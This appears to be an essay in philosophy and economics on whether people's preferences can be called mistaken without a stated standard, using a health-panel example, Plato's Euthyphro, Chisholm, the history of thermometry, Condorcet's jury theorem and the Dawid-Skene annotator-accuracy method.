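They also point out that economists who treat everyone as rational make assumptions that choices can't confirm. Imagine a woman who would be happiest if someone imposed a painful death on her, but who prefers cake whenever she has a choice. She would always choose cake, as anyone else would. Nobody believes that such a person exists, but people's choices alone can't rule her out.

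The method also needs facts to compare beliefs with. *A Subjective Theory of Belief in the Gambler's Fallacy* (Noor and Payró, 2026) defines the belief that a run will reverse without assuming an objective random process, so a person can hold the belief without being mistaken. Someone who expects tails after a run of heads would be right about a machine built to alternate. We can call the bettor mistaken because we know that her coin is fair.

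The method is harder to apply to people's predictions about their own wants. Kőszegi and Rabin describe an experiment in which heroin addicts put a price on a future dose of a heroin substitute. Those who were satiated offered significantly less than those who were craving, although both groups were choosing for the same future occasion. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that even experienced addicts underestimate a craving when they don't feel it. But the prices would differ in the same way if the craving group had overestimated how much the dose would be worth to them later, so we need something besides the prices to tell which group was wrong.

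### Learning biases from data

Armstrong and Mindermann review attempts to have computers learn people's biases from data, but these attempts still rely on assumptions about rationality. In some, the researchers choose in advance which biases to look for, such as short-sightedness. Another starts from a planner that is *noisily rational*, meaning that it chooses better options more often than worse ones, and adjusts that planner to fit the data.

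*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) instead proposes training a model on tasks where researchers know people's goals or can label them. For instance, we could pay Clara to find the exit of a maze, record her wrong turns, and use what we learn to interpret her behaviour when we don't know what she wants. This works only if she wants the money and her errors in the maze help predict her errors elsewhere.

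Economists have studied the same problem for decades in models of choices over time. Rawat and Rust (2026) note in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a researcher can always fit a person's behaviour perfectly by setting the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This treats whatever the person does most often as what they want most. To do better, researchers often assume that people's beliefs about the future are correct, and that the value of at least one action in each situation is already known. For example, one study of readers of serialised fiction sets the value of giving up on a story at zero.

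Other studies assume a goal and infer the beliefs. In one, researchers assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game, which let them estimate how the players thought serve direction affected their chances. Rawat and Rust say there has been relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people whose rationality is limited, or on telling whether such people fail because they can't find the best option or because their beliefs are irrational.

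*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that even if someone plans optimally, her behaviour in one environment can't fully determine her rewards. Different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour there but to different behaviour if the environment changes. Rawat and Rust report that we can identify an optimal planner's rewards, up to a constant, by watching her in two sufficiently different environments. We can't rely on this method if we don't know how she plans.

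Recent papers infer a surprising amount about people from their choices, but each makes assumptions about how they choose. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) studies when choices reveal how much people overweight the present, assuming that their expectations are correct and that they otherwise follow a particular model of decision-making. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) shows how the frequencies of people's choices can reveal both their values and the range of their beliefs, within a model of how they use information. Such assumptions can't always be relaxed, even slightly. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) finds that choice frequencies determine the mix of preferences behind them if all the preferences fit the standard theory of choice under risk, but may not under a very similar theory.

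The mirror-image problem is clear in the model in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), where the odds of choosing one lottery over another depend on the difference in their expected value multiplied by the chooser's sensitivity to value. Reversing the sign of both numbers leaves the product unchanged, so someone drawn towards what she values behaves exactly like someone with the opposite values who is drawn away from them. The paper recovers both values and sensitivity by assuming that sensitivity is positive and by fixing which outcomes are worst and best.

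### How much we have to assume

The official can't tell from behaviour alone which preferences are mistaken, so any method that separates values from errors must assume something about what people value or how rational they are. Even treating every choice as correct assumes that people are perfectly competent, and their behaviour fits that assumption no better than it fits the assumption that they are perfectly inept. This partly supports the critic on the health panel, who thinks we need a stated standard before we can discount anyone's preferences.

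But the theorem doesn't show that the official needs a complete theory of the good, or even a list of good things. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) comes closer to requiring such a theory. It argues that we could ask a person to make infinitely many comparisons, and that we can't decide which to ask about without a substantive theory of what values are and how they are structured. This seems too strong in general. Kőszegi and Rabin knew which bets to offer because they assumed that people like money, and they could infer a taste for blueberries without a theory of what it is to value something. The claim is more plausible for questions about friendship or fairness, where no single assumption is as safe as the assumption that people like money.

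The official could find out what Ruth believes about early detection by offering her a choice of two bets. One pays £10 if more than half of the cancers that screening finds would have killed the patient, and the other pays £10 if fewer than half would have. If Ruth bets on more than half, and we assume that she wants the £10, she has revealed a belief that conflicts with the analysts' figures. The official would still need Ruth's exchange rate between deaths and breathlessness. A bet would reveal nothing useful about Owen, who already accepts the figures. He disagrees with the official about value, and assuming that he likes money doesn't settle that disagreement.

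## Whether the standard must be stated, or cases can be judged first

The critic's third premise is that one must be able to state the standard before one can tell which preferences fall short of it. Socrates makes a similar demand in Plato's *Euthyphro*. Euthyphro is prosecuting his own father for murder. The father had tied up a labourer who had killed a servant and thrown him into a ditch, where he died of cold and hunger while the father waited for advice from Athens on what to do with him. Euthyphro's family think it impious to prosecute one's father. Euthyphro is sure that it is pious and claims exact knowledge of such matters, so Socrates asks him what piety is. He wants "a standard to which I may look, and by which I may measure actions", rather than two or three examples.

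The official is in much the same position as Euthyphro. She is confident in her judgments about four cases, but she can't state the standard she uses.

### What a stated standard is good for

Socrates points out that people settle disagreements about numbers by calculating and disagreements about weight by weighing, but quarrel about good and evil because they have no such procedure. If the official wrote down a formula, such as counting fifty people relieved as equal to one death prevented, anyone could check her arithmetic. The panel could also catch her if she disregarded Owen's ranking but kept that of another member who had given the same reason. Economists who ask their colleagues to state the values behind their advice want similar benefits.

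The panel could get some of these benefits without a formula by showing the official the same ranking on different days and under different names, to see whether her verdict changes. But she would pass that test if she made the same mistake both times.

A stated standard can also be useless. Euthyphro's first general answer is that pious acts are the ones dear to the gods. But the gods quarrel, so the same act may be dear to Zeus and hateful to Cronos. He then accepts that pious acts are those all the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love these acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. Euthyphro says the gods love them because they are pious. In that case the gods are responding to something in the acts, and Euthyphro still hasn't explained what it is. The official would have the same trouble if she defined a mistaken preference as one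 that all experienced judges reject, because Owen could ask why the judges reject it.

### Geach's objection

In 1966 the philosopher Peter Geach accused Plato's Socrates of a fallacy. In *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*, Wolfsdorf (2020) quotes the two claims Geach attributed to Socrates: that if you know you are applying a term correctly, you must be able to give a general criterion for it, and that it is no use looking for the term's meaning through examples. Geach answered that "we know heaps of things" without being able to define our terms. People can start from agreed examples and look for a criterion that fits them, or start from an agreed criterion and use it to test examples. If they agree on neither, they are stuck, because they can't tell whether they mean the same thing by the word.

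This is a good reply to premise 3 if the premise is meant to cover every case. Nobody needs a definition of welfare to see that Lonnie, the dehydrated traveller, was wrong to want milk. The reply is less helpful with Owen. The panel could start from Lonnie and similar examples and look for a criterion, but more than one will fit. Bernheim's definition and a list of good things would both count Lonnie's craving as a mistake, but they can give different results for Owen.

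Some scholars, including Gregory Vlastos, think that Socrates demanded definitions only for controversial cases, such as a son's prosecution of his father. They can point to another dialogue, where he grants that soldiers who hold their rank are brave and asks what they have in common with other brave people. Wolfsdorf argues that Plato gave Socrates the stronger view, partly because Socrates also rejects examples that seemed obvious. Most Greeks would have counted harming an enemy as just, but Socrates argues that it is never just to harm anyone. So the examples everybody agrees on, which Geach wants to start from, may be wrong.

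*Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"* defends Socrates in another way. For Plato, a person who claims to know something must be able to explain it. Someone without a general account of piety can't know that an example of it is genuine, but can still use the example to look for the account. If "know" has this demanding sense, Socrates and Geach disagree less than they seem to. The official can then admit that she doesn't know Owen is mistaken while still believing it for good reason. Wolfsdorf observes that Socrates strongly believed it would be unjust to escape from prison, though he didn't claim to know it. He stayed and was executed. However, he was risking his own life on an unexplained belief, while the official proposes to take away other people's votes.

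### Starting from cases or from a criterion

Chisholm (1982) asks in *The Problem of the Criterion* how we can tell real knowledge from what only seems to be knowledge. He borrows Descartes's comparison of our beliefs to a pile of apples that we want to sort. We can sort apples because we already know how good ones look and taste. To sort beliefs we need a method, and some methods are bad. We test a method by checking whether it picks out good beliefs, but to do that we must already be able to recognise good beliefs.

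Chisholm describes three responses to this circle. *Methodists* start from a criterion and use it to sort the cases. *Particularists* start from cases they are sure of and look for a criterion that fits. Sceptics hold that we would need each before the other, so we can't start at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* mentions a moral version with two questions: which actions are right, and what are the criteria of right action? We can ask the same questions about preferences. The critic on the panel is then a methodist and the official a particularist.

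Chisholm sides with the particularists. He complains that methodists begin with a sweeping generalisation and give no reason for choosing it. Hume, for example, began with the principle that knowledge of the world must come from sense experience, and on Chisholm's reading he could not then claim to know that there were trees or houses. Chisholm would rather reject the principle than deny that we know such things. The official can make a similar complaint about the demand for a formula. If she chose the figure of fifty because it gave the right verdicts, she had already judged the cases without it. If she took it from a survey or a vote, she needs a reason to trust that source on this question.

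Chisholm also does what premise 3 forbids. He explains knowledge by saying that some states of mind are preferable to others. For example, believing something can be preferable to suspending judgment about it. He writes that anyone who prefers the worse state "is mistaken in his preference". He does not define "preferable", though he thinks logicians can state axioms for it.

He concedes that "we can deal with the problem only by begging the question". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a particularist can't give reasons for her starting cases without either choosing new ones or ceasing to be a particularist. Sankey, in *Relativism, Particularism and Reflective Equilibrium*, proposes combining particularism with *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is warranted if it comes from a process that reliably leads to the truth. This helps the official when she judges which of two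 patients is worse off, since her answers agree with what the patients later say. It doesn't help much when she weighs a death against breathlessness, because nobody can later report the right answer.

### Revising both

The official can revise either the judgments about the cases or the criterion. The philosopher John Rawls popularized a method called *reflective equilibrium*, in which a person compares her judgments about cases with the principles that seem to explain them, and revises whichever convinces her less until they fit together.

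Suppose the official applies her figure of fifty to a new choice, between preventing one death and relieving a hundred people. Relief scores 100 and preventing the death scores 50, but she finds that she would prevent the death. If she trusts that judgment, she must raise the figure above a hundred. Screening then scores more than 5 × 100 − 15 × 2 = 470, against 400 for the lung course, so Owen's ranking is right by her own formula. She can accept this, take back her judgment about the new choice, or conclude that no single exchange rate fits every case, perhaps because some breathless people are much worse off than others.

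This better explains why she takes back every figure when she considers the next case. The figure of fifty was wrong but useful, since without it she might never have noticed that her verdict on Owen conflicts with what she would do about the hundred. So stating a standard can help a judge a lot, even though she doesn't have to state it before judging cases. But if Owen goes through the same process, he may settle on 120 while she settles on 70, and the method gives neither of them a reason to accept the other's figure.

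### Comparing without an ideal

Perhaps the panel can compare two programmes with much less than a complete standard. Sen (2008), in *The Idea of Justice*, criticises political philosophers for starting with a description of a perfectly just society. To argue that a Picasso is better than a Dalí, he says, we don't have to identify the perfect picture. He argues that we can also compare the United States of the time, where more than 40 million people had no medical insurance, with an otherwise identical society where everyone was insured, though neither would be perfectly just.

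Hinsch (2011) objects that we can't understand what it is to advance justice without some idea of what ideal justice requires. Even if Hinsch is wrong, we need something to compare the options by. Valentini, in *A Paradigm Shift in Theorizing about Justice*, reports that Sen relies on criteria such as hunger, illiteracy and torture. In another of Sen's examples, mentioned in La Vie des idées, we can compare two mountains without knowing that Everest is the highest. But we compare them by height, and anyone can say what height is. The paintings are a better example for the official, because many people can judge between two paintings without being able to state a rule, though they often disagree.

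The insurance example is easy because, as described, nobody has to give anything up, whereas the panel has to weigh deaths against breathlessness. Kamm notes in *Sen on Justice and Rights* that Sen accepts incomplete rankings, which settle some comparisons and leave others open. The official can be sure, without a formula, that a screening programme that leads to fifteen unnecessary treatments is worse than one that prevents as many deaths with only five. That doesn't show that she can rank screening against the lung course.

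### Thermometers before a definition of temperature

Scientists have had to correct their measurements without an agreed definition of what they were measuring. *Inventing Temperature*, by the philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang, describes how they did this for temperature. NYU's course notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, quote the astronomer Edmond Halley, who complained in 1693 that each thermometer maker kept his own standard, "without any agreement or reference to one another". People had been correcting thermometers for generations by 1848, when William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a definition of temperature independent of any particular substance.

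Early thermometer makers began with sensation. People could feel that boiling water is hotter than snow, which gave them an ordering but no numbers. They trusted a liquid in a tube because it generally rose when things felt hotter, and then used it to correct what they felt. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and then put both in lukewarm water, the lukewarm water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but the liquid in the tube stands at a single height. NYU's reading questions cover Chang's "principle of respect", which allows people to start from an existing standard, such as sensation, without having proved that it is the best one, and to correct it later.

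Makers also needed *fixed points*, events that always happen at the same temperature. The boiling of water was an obvious candidate, but water can sometimes get hotter than its usual boiling point without boiling, so investigators had to check how fixed the point was. Even good fixed points settled only two places on the scale. In NYU's notes, mercury, alcohol and water thermometers all agree at 0 and 100 degrees, but when the mercury thermometer reads 25, the alcohol one reads 22 and the water one reads 5. Finding out which is right leads back to Chisholm's circle, because we would need to know how each liquid expands as it warms, and to measure that we would need a thermometer we already knew to be right.

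In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault made progress with a more modest test, checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other when built differently. A single situation can't have several temperatures, so a type of thermometer that gives several is faulty. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* reports that the air thermometer behaved more consistently than its rivals. Regnault could always have varied something else, so he had no final proof and at some point had to judge the agreement good enough. He also never established that air expands evenly with temperature. Chang calls this kind of progress *epistemic iteration*, which The HPS Podcast describes as starting from an imperfect position and using the results to correct it.

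So Halley was right that people needed a public standard, but they first needed shared fixed points and a way to compare instruments. They could write both down without defining temperature.

Preferences offer some of the same resources. The official can order many pairs of patients by how badly off they are, much as people could order things by how hot they felt. Judgments that everybody shares, such as that agony is worse than a slight pain, can serve as fixed points. Agreement between methods is harder to get. In the coffee-mug experiment, people who sold the mug valued it far more than people who chose between it and money. If the same person would give both answers, these methods fail a test like Regnault's. They might pass it for Norma's taste in fruit, if she chose apples over pears no matter who asked her or how.

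Someone could instead say that each type of thermometer defines its own temperature, so mercury and water thermometers never disagree and neither can be mistaken. This view is odd for heat, but a similar view is more tempting for preferences. If Bernheim is right that a person weighs her feelings to form a preference only when someone asks her to choose, two ways of asking may produce two preferences, and neither answer would show that the other is mistaken.

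### A bias that every judge shares

The critic can accept all this and still worry that the judges agree because they make the same mistake. Suppose ten officials with long experience on hospital wards all judge that screening is the better programme. Of the twenty patients treated each year, five would have died without screening, but nobody can tell which five. The twenty may all believe that screening saved their lives, and the officials have listened to patients like them for years. The officials give steady answers that match each other's and what the patients later say, which were the signs that an official might grasp a standard she couldn't state. Statistical methods that pick out a judge who often departs from the rest won't detect a mistake that all the judges share.

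A stated standard would help, because if the officials had to add points for each death prevented and subtract points for each unnecessary treatment, someone would try to count both and find that the patients' stories can't supply the numbers. But if the officials chose the points to match their existing verdicts, they would write their bias into the formula. Similarly, a Greek who wrote down that justice includes harming one's enemies would have given Socrates something to attack, but writing it down wouldn't have made it right.

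Thermometry had a similar problem. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank in them, and his critics preferred other methods. According to Chang, quoted in NYU's notes, the critics' standards were as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and "their main strength was in their agreement with each other". That agreement was still some evidence of accuracy, because the methods relied on different assumptions. Timing how long a hot object takes to cool requires an assumption about cooling, while an air thermometer requires one about how air expands. Both could give the same wrong temperature only if two unrelated errors happened to match.

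Ten officials from the same wards are likely to share the same errors. The panel would learn more from a trial that compares deaths among screened and unscreened people, or from asking someone who has lived with breathlessness. A bias that everyone shares about what matters would be harder to detect. If it is a mistake to mind a pain less because it is past, almost everyone makes it, and it isn't clear who could point it out.

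### The smoker and the hard worker

A smoker may crave a cigarette and wish that he didn't. He says so whether the craving is strong or weak, he gives his cigarettes to a friend so that he can't reach them, and a year after stopping he is glad he stopped. These are different kinds of evidence, so they are unlikely to all be misleading in the same direction. We still have to assume that the wish he stands by counts for more than the craving, which is a normative assumption that behaviour can't establish, but he assumes it too. We can call the craving mistaken without a stated theory of the good life, and we would have a reason to doubt any theory that implied otherwise. Premise 3 is therefore too strong as a general claim.

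In another example, Hannah works seventy hours a week and puts off nearly everything she enjoys. Her brother Leo takes most afternoons off to swim and has few savings. Each thinks the other is mistaken. If Hannah expects to retire at fifty and her salary won't allow it, she has made a factual error like Ruth's. But they could both have their facts right and still disagree. Their friends are divided, including the ones who have tried both ways of living. Hannah may regret the work at sixty, or Leo may regret the swimming, but neither regret would show that the older self's view should overrule the younger self's. Everyone agrees that it is bad to work without any pleasure until you die, and bad to be destitute at seventy, but this doesn't settle the disagreement because Hannah and Leo are both avoiding those outcomes.

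If an official disregarded Hannah's preference because she could just see that it was mistaken, the official would be relying on a judgment that equally experienced people reject. The critic is right to ask the official for a standard here. Stating one probably won't settle the matter, since Hannah can call it arbitrary, as Chisholm did with Hume's principle. But Hannah would know what she was rejecting, and she could look for cases where the official herself wouldn't apply it.

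Owen's preference is more like Hannah's than like the smoker's craving. He has read the analysts' figures and doesn't disown his ranking, and other people who accept the same figures disagree about which programme is better. The official can tell the smoker that his craving is a mistake and expect him to agree. But before she discounts Owen's vote, she should show him the fifty and let him dispute it.

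## What polls can and cannot settle on hard questions

Hannah's and Leo's friends can't agree on which of the two has the better life, and the health panel can't agree on how many people must be relieved of breathlessness to make up for one death. Whether asking a few thousand more people would help depends on how their answers are connected to the right answer.

### A dessert, a drug and two lives

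Suppose a host asks thirty guests which dessert to serve, and eighteen say lemon tart while twelve say chocolate mousse. If she just wants to serve what most of them want, their answers settle the question. They don't settle what the guests will enjoy, since some may never have tried the mousse. She then asks the same guests whether a new drug lowers blood pressure, and eighteen say it does. Those answers are at most evidence, and poor evidence compared with a clinical trial. If all thirty changed their minds, she should serve the mousse instead, but the drug's effect would be the same.

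Now she asks whose life is better, and eighteen say Hannah's. If they changed their minds, would Hannah's life become the worse one? Someone who agrees with Parfit that aims can be mistaken no matter what people want will say no, and will treat this poll like the one about the drug. Someone who thinks welfare means getting what you want will also say no, because on that view Hannah's and Leo's welfare depends on what they want for themselves, not on what thirty other people want for them. The poll resembles the vote on dessert only if a society's shared opinion makes one life better than another.

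Health agencies face a practical version of this question when they compare illnesses. In a 2000 paper, Hausman considers the suggestion that the World Health Organization should "just ask" people. A survey could show whether people in some society consider blindness a more serious disability than deafness. If the agency only needs to find the social consensus, he writes, its difficulties are sociological and psychometric, not ethical. But he thinks people turn to surveys because the ethical questions are so hard, and he calls this a counsel of despair. If administrators, economists, philosophers and theologians are all baffled, he argues, members of the public who take the questions seriously must be baffled too.

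The argument applies equally to hard questions of fact. When specialists can't tell whether a drug works, nobody expects to find out by surveying the public. But the argument oversimplifies a little, because deaf people know things about deafness that theologians don't, and a crowd's combined judgement can be more accurate than its members' individual judgements. In 1907 Francis Galton reported on a competition at a fair to guess the weight of an ox after slaughter and dressing. The guesses varied widely, but the middle one was within one per cent of the true weight, which Galton could establish only because the ox had been weighed.

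Hausman calls ordinary people's moral judgments raw material for philosophers to articulate and criticise, much as native speakers' judgments about sentences are raw material for theories of grammar. The comparison may give the public more authority than he intends. If every English speaker came to accept a construction, it would be good English, and a linguist who objected would be wrong. But a critic of slavery would not have been wrong just because everyone else in their society accepted it.

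### Condorcet's theorem

A precise argument for trusting a crowd is the *jury theorem*, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns votes between two options, one of which is correct. Suppose three people vote independently and each has a 0.6 chance of being right. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, compared with 0.6 for a single voter. With eleven such voters the probability is about 0.75, and with 101 it is about 0.98.

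If each voter has only a 0.4 chance of being right, the majority of three is right with probability 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.352. Adding voters lowers this probability, and the majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

Hawthorne uses results of this kind to argue that the purpose of a ballot is at least sometimes to identify the policy that best promotes the public good. On this view, people should vote according to their own best judgment and not follow a bloc.

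The same reasoning applies to the health panel if one programme really is better and each member independently has a 0.6 chance of preferring it. Suppose the two programmes seemed equally likely to be better before the vote. A 7 to 5 vote for screening is (0.6 ÷ 0.4)² = 2.25 times as likely if screening is better as it is if the lung course is better, so the chance that screening is better is 2.25 ÷ 3.25, or about 69%. Only the margin of two votes affects this result. If the official disregarded four members, as she proposes, the vote would be 5 to 3 for the lung course. The margin would still be two, so the panel would provide equally strong evidence for the opposite conclusion. She can reply that the eight remaining members are more reliable than the four she removed, but she would then have to show that the four are mistaken.

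According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the main philosophical commitment of these theorems is that there are facts, independent of the vote, about which decision is correct. The entry says that preferences could be correct or incorrect in this sense, but that this is more controversial than saying so of beliefs.

### Whether anyone can know that voters are reliable

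Condorcet's jury theorem implies that the majority in a large electorate is almost always right if each voter is more likely than not to be right, and almost always wrong if each is more likely to be wrong. The theorem is of little use until we know which condition holds. Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, suggest working backwards from the result. In a large electorate of independent and equally competent voters, the share who vote for the correct option will be close to each voter's chance of being right. So if the vote splits 60 to 40, that chance is about 0.6 or about 0.4, depending on which option is correct, and the votes alone don't show that.

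We might choose between the two by charitably assuming that our fellow citizens are more likely to be right than wrong. Goodin and Estlund note that this is easier after a landslide. When the vote splits 70 to 30, a charitable observer may find it incredible that the average voter is right only 30% of the time. When it splits 50.1 to 49.9, the same observer has little reason to think the average voter is right 50.1% of the time rather than 49.9%.

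But a landslide can also be a reason to doubt the result. The United States Senate passed the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, which authorised military action in Vietnam, by 88 votes to 2. Goodin and Estlund find it hard to believe that senators are right 98% of the time on any subject, or only 2% of the time. They think it more plausible that the senators all relied on the same biased source, President Johnson's fabrications.

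Shared sources are a problem even if voters never talk to each other, because two people who read the same misleading report are likely to make the same mistake. Suppose the available evidence is sound on 80% of questions, where each voter is right with probability 0.7, and misleading on the other 20%, where each is right with probability 0.3. Each voter is then right 62% of the time overall. In a large electorate, the majority will be right on almost all of the questions with sound evidence and wrong on almost all of the others, so it can't do better than about 80%, however many people vote. Applying Condorcet's theorem to the 62% average would wrongly predict a nearly infallible majority.

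The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general conflict between assuming that voters' errors are independent and assuming that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. We can make the first assumption only after we take into account everything that influences all the voters. Some of those influences will be misleading, and when they are, we can no longer make the second assumption. Discussion before a vote gives people more influences in common, though according to the entry it should usually make them better judges too.

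We could find out how reliable the voters are about the drug by asking them about older drugs and comparing their answers with trial results. There are no trial results for the choice between Hannah's life and Leo's. We could check whether people agree that agony is worse than a slight pain, but nearly everyone would pass, and people who judge the easy cases well may still judge the hard ones badly. Goodin and Estlund also argue that voters' competence must vary between issues, since different votes have different margins.

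Some democratic theorists accept a standard that is independent of the vote without claiming to know what it requires. In 1986 the philosopher Joshua Cohen described an "epistemic" conception of democracy, in which there is a correct answer about the common good that doesn't depend on how people vote, voters express beliefs about that answer rather than wishes, and they adjust their beliefs in light of what others think. This description of voting is coherent even if nobody states the standard. The jury theorem also requires only that a correct answer exists. But anyone who relies on the theorem to trust a majority needs a reason to think that the voters are more often right than wrong, and it is hard to see how they could have one unless they can recognise some right answers.

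Estlund makes a related point about taxation. If progressive income taxes are more just than a flat rate, then a decision procedure's tendency to produce them must count in its favour. But people disagree widely about what justice requires, and he thinks no citizen is required to defer to another's expertise. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund calls it a fallacy to infer that someone should be in charge because she knows better what to do. So even if the official is right about Owen's preference, she needs a further argument to justify disregarding his vote.

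Instead of voting, the panel could average its members' estimates. In the last round of their argument, Owen settled on 120 breathless people relieved for each death prevented, and the official settled on 70. The average is 95, which would give screening a score of 5 × 95 − 15 × 2 = 445 and put it ahead of the lung course's 400. The law of large numbers supports averaging when many independent estimates scatter around the true figure without leaning to one side, because their average will then approach it. It is reasonable to expect this of guesses at an ox's weight. Averaging estimates of how deaths compare with breathlessness assumes that there is a true figure and that people's errors about it cancel out. A panel might still use 95 as a fair compromise between Owen and the official, but it would not be a measurement.

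### Preferences as evidence of welfare

Polls seem more promising when each person answers only about her own life. Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson argue that economists can use people's preferences to judge their welfare without believing that welfare consists in satisfying those preferences. On their *evidential view*, a person's preferences are fallible evidence of what is good for her when she is well informed, judges competently and aims at her own benefit.

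Hersch illustrates the conditions with someone choosing whether to drink water containing arsenic. If she knows about the arsenic, can see that dying would be bad for her and is thinking of herself, she won't drink it. She might drink it because she doesn't know what arsenic is, or because she is in such a fragile state that she wrongly thinks death would be good for her. She might also drink it because nothing else will convince the authorities that millions of people are about to drink the same water. In that last case she makes no error, but her choice is still bad evidence of what is good for her.

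Adler defends polls about welfare but lists several ways they can fail. Respondents may answer on moral grounds instead of considering their own welfare, lack information, make little mental effort or lie. Questions may be badly formulated, and samples may be unrepresentative. A careful pollster can reduce most of these problems without a theory of welfare. But Adler's list also includes distorted preferences, and to recognise those, the pollster needs some idea of what an undistorted preference would be.

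People may also lack a settled preference to report. Hausman's example is Maryanne, a long-standing vegetarian who is unlikely to order a steak on a whim. However, she may make up her ranking of unfamiliar vegetarian dishes at a Chinese restaurant on the spot, and it might have been different if the menu had been printed in another font. A poll would be good evidence of whether she wants steak, but her answers about the unfamiliar dishes might mostly reflect how the menu was presented.

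Some people, such as young children, can't answer for themselves, so health economists who want to know how bad an illness is for children have asked a representative sample of adults. Hausman, in *Keynote II*, a conference lecture, argues that this is problematic and casts doubt on the general practice of assigning values by asking for preferences. On the evidential view, the problem is that an adult who reports which illness she would rather a child had isn't choosing for her own benefit, and may know little about what either illness is like for a child.

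Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, objects that defenders of the evidential view still have to show that people's self-interested preferences are reliable enough evidence of their welfare, or are in some other sense the best evidence available. The jury theorem raises a similar difficulty, because someone has to show that voters are more often right than wrong. Hausman answers that we can use platitudes about welfare to tell when people judge well.

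Platitudes can rule out some evidence. Hersch cites an experiment in which people who had just found a dime on a copying machine reported being much happier with their lives as a whole. Everyone agrees that finding ten cents doesn't make a life much better, so those people were not judging their lives competently then. But if platitudes settled every case, nobody would need to ask people what they prefer. Hersch suggests a charitable reading, in which economists use platitudes to identify the kinds of situation where people judge well, then rely on people's choices in similar situations that no platitude covers. They could do this to decide, for example, whether school uniforms should be cotton or polyester.

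He himself objects that even this reading gives economists no reason to rely on preferences instead of some other measure. If platitudes justify treating people's choices as evidence, they may also justify using what people say about their satisfaction with life, or minute-by-minute reports of pain. These measures can conflict. In a study of colonoscopy patients, the patients' later preferences had almost no correlation with how long the procedure lasted (0.03), but a much higher correlation (0.67) with the average of their mean pain over the last three minutes and their worst pain.

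Suppose one procedure lasts ten minutes at a steady pain of 7 out of 10. Another adds five minutes at a pain of 2. If we add up the pain minute by minute, the shorter procedure scores 70 and the longer one 80, so the longer one is worse. The rule that fits the patients' preferences averages the worst and final pain. It gives the shorter procedure 7 and the longer one (7 + 2) ÷ 2 = 4.5, so the longer one is better. Hersch thinks that policy-makers who face such conflicts between measures must commit to a theory of well-being, choose a measure for practical reasons such as convenience, or stop trying to promote well-being.

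That may be too pessimistic about this case. We could ask a patient why she prefers the longer procedure. If she thinks it involved less total pain, she has made a mistake like Norma's about the box of fruit, and we can correct it by showing her the record. But if she has seen the record and would still accept ten more units of pain for a gentle ending, the two measures really conflict. Someone who then calls her mistaken is claiming that total pain is what matters.

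### Finding errors without an answer key

Statisticians can sometimes find out who makes mistakes without knowing any of the right answers. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known method in 1979, for cases such as several anaesthetists rating the same patients' fitness for surgery. People now use it to check the annotators who label data for AI models.

Suppose Asha, Ben and Cal each answer the same thousand yes-or-no questions. The true answer is yes for half of them, but we don't know which half. Asha and Ben agree on 74% of the questions, Asha and Cal on 66%, and Ben and Cal on 62%. Asha agrees most with the others, so she is probably the most accurate of the three, but we can be more exact.

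Two people agree on a yes-or-no question when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent and their accuracies are a and b, they will agree at a rate of ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). The calculation is easier if we double each accuracy and subtract 1, which gives a score of 1 to someone who is always right, 0 to someone who guesses and −1 to someone who is always wrong. If we do the same to an agreement rate, we get the product of the two people's scores:

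- Asha's score × Ben's score = 2 × 0.74 − 1 = 0.48
- Asha's score × Cal's score = 2 × 0.66 − 1 = 0.32
- Ben's score × Cal's score = 2 × 0.62 − 1 = 0.24

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the last gives the square of Asha's score: 0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24 = 0.64. Her score is therefore 0.8 or −0.8. If it is 0.8, Ben's is 0.6 and Cal's is 0.4, so the three accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The same agreement rates also fit scores of −0.8 for Asha, −0.6 for Ben and −0.4 for Cal, which would make their accuracies 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

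Armstrong and Mindermann found the same kind of mirror image in explanations of behaviour. The version we choose can change which answer is favoured. Suppose Ben and Cal answer yes to a question and Asha answers no. With the higher accuracies, the odds in favour of yes are (0.8 ÷ 0.2) × (0.7 ÷ 0.3) to (0.9 ÷ 0.1), or about 9.3 to 9, so Ben and Cal narrowly outweigh Asha. With the lower accuracies, the same calculation favours no.

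A little outside information would show whether Asha's accuracy is 0.9 or 0.1. If we knew that the true answer was yes for 90% of the questions, we could count how often she said yes, which would be 82% of the time if her accuracy was 0.9 and 18% if it was 0.1. We could also look up a few of the answers, or assume that most people do better than guessing. Researchers usually make that last assumption, often by starting from the majority's answers. Dawid and Skene's procedure starts from a guess at the true answers, uses it to estimate each person's error rates, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. It also allows more than two answers and lets a person make one kind of error more often than another, whereas the calculation for Asha assumes that she is equally accurate when the answer is yes and when it is no.

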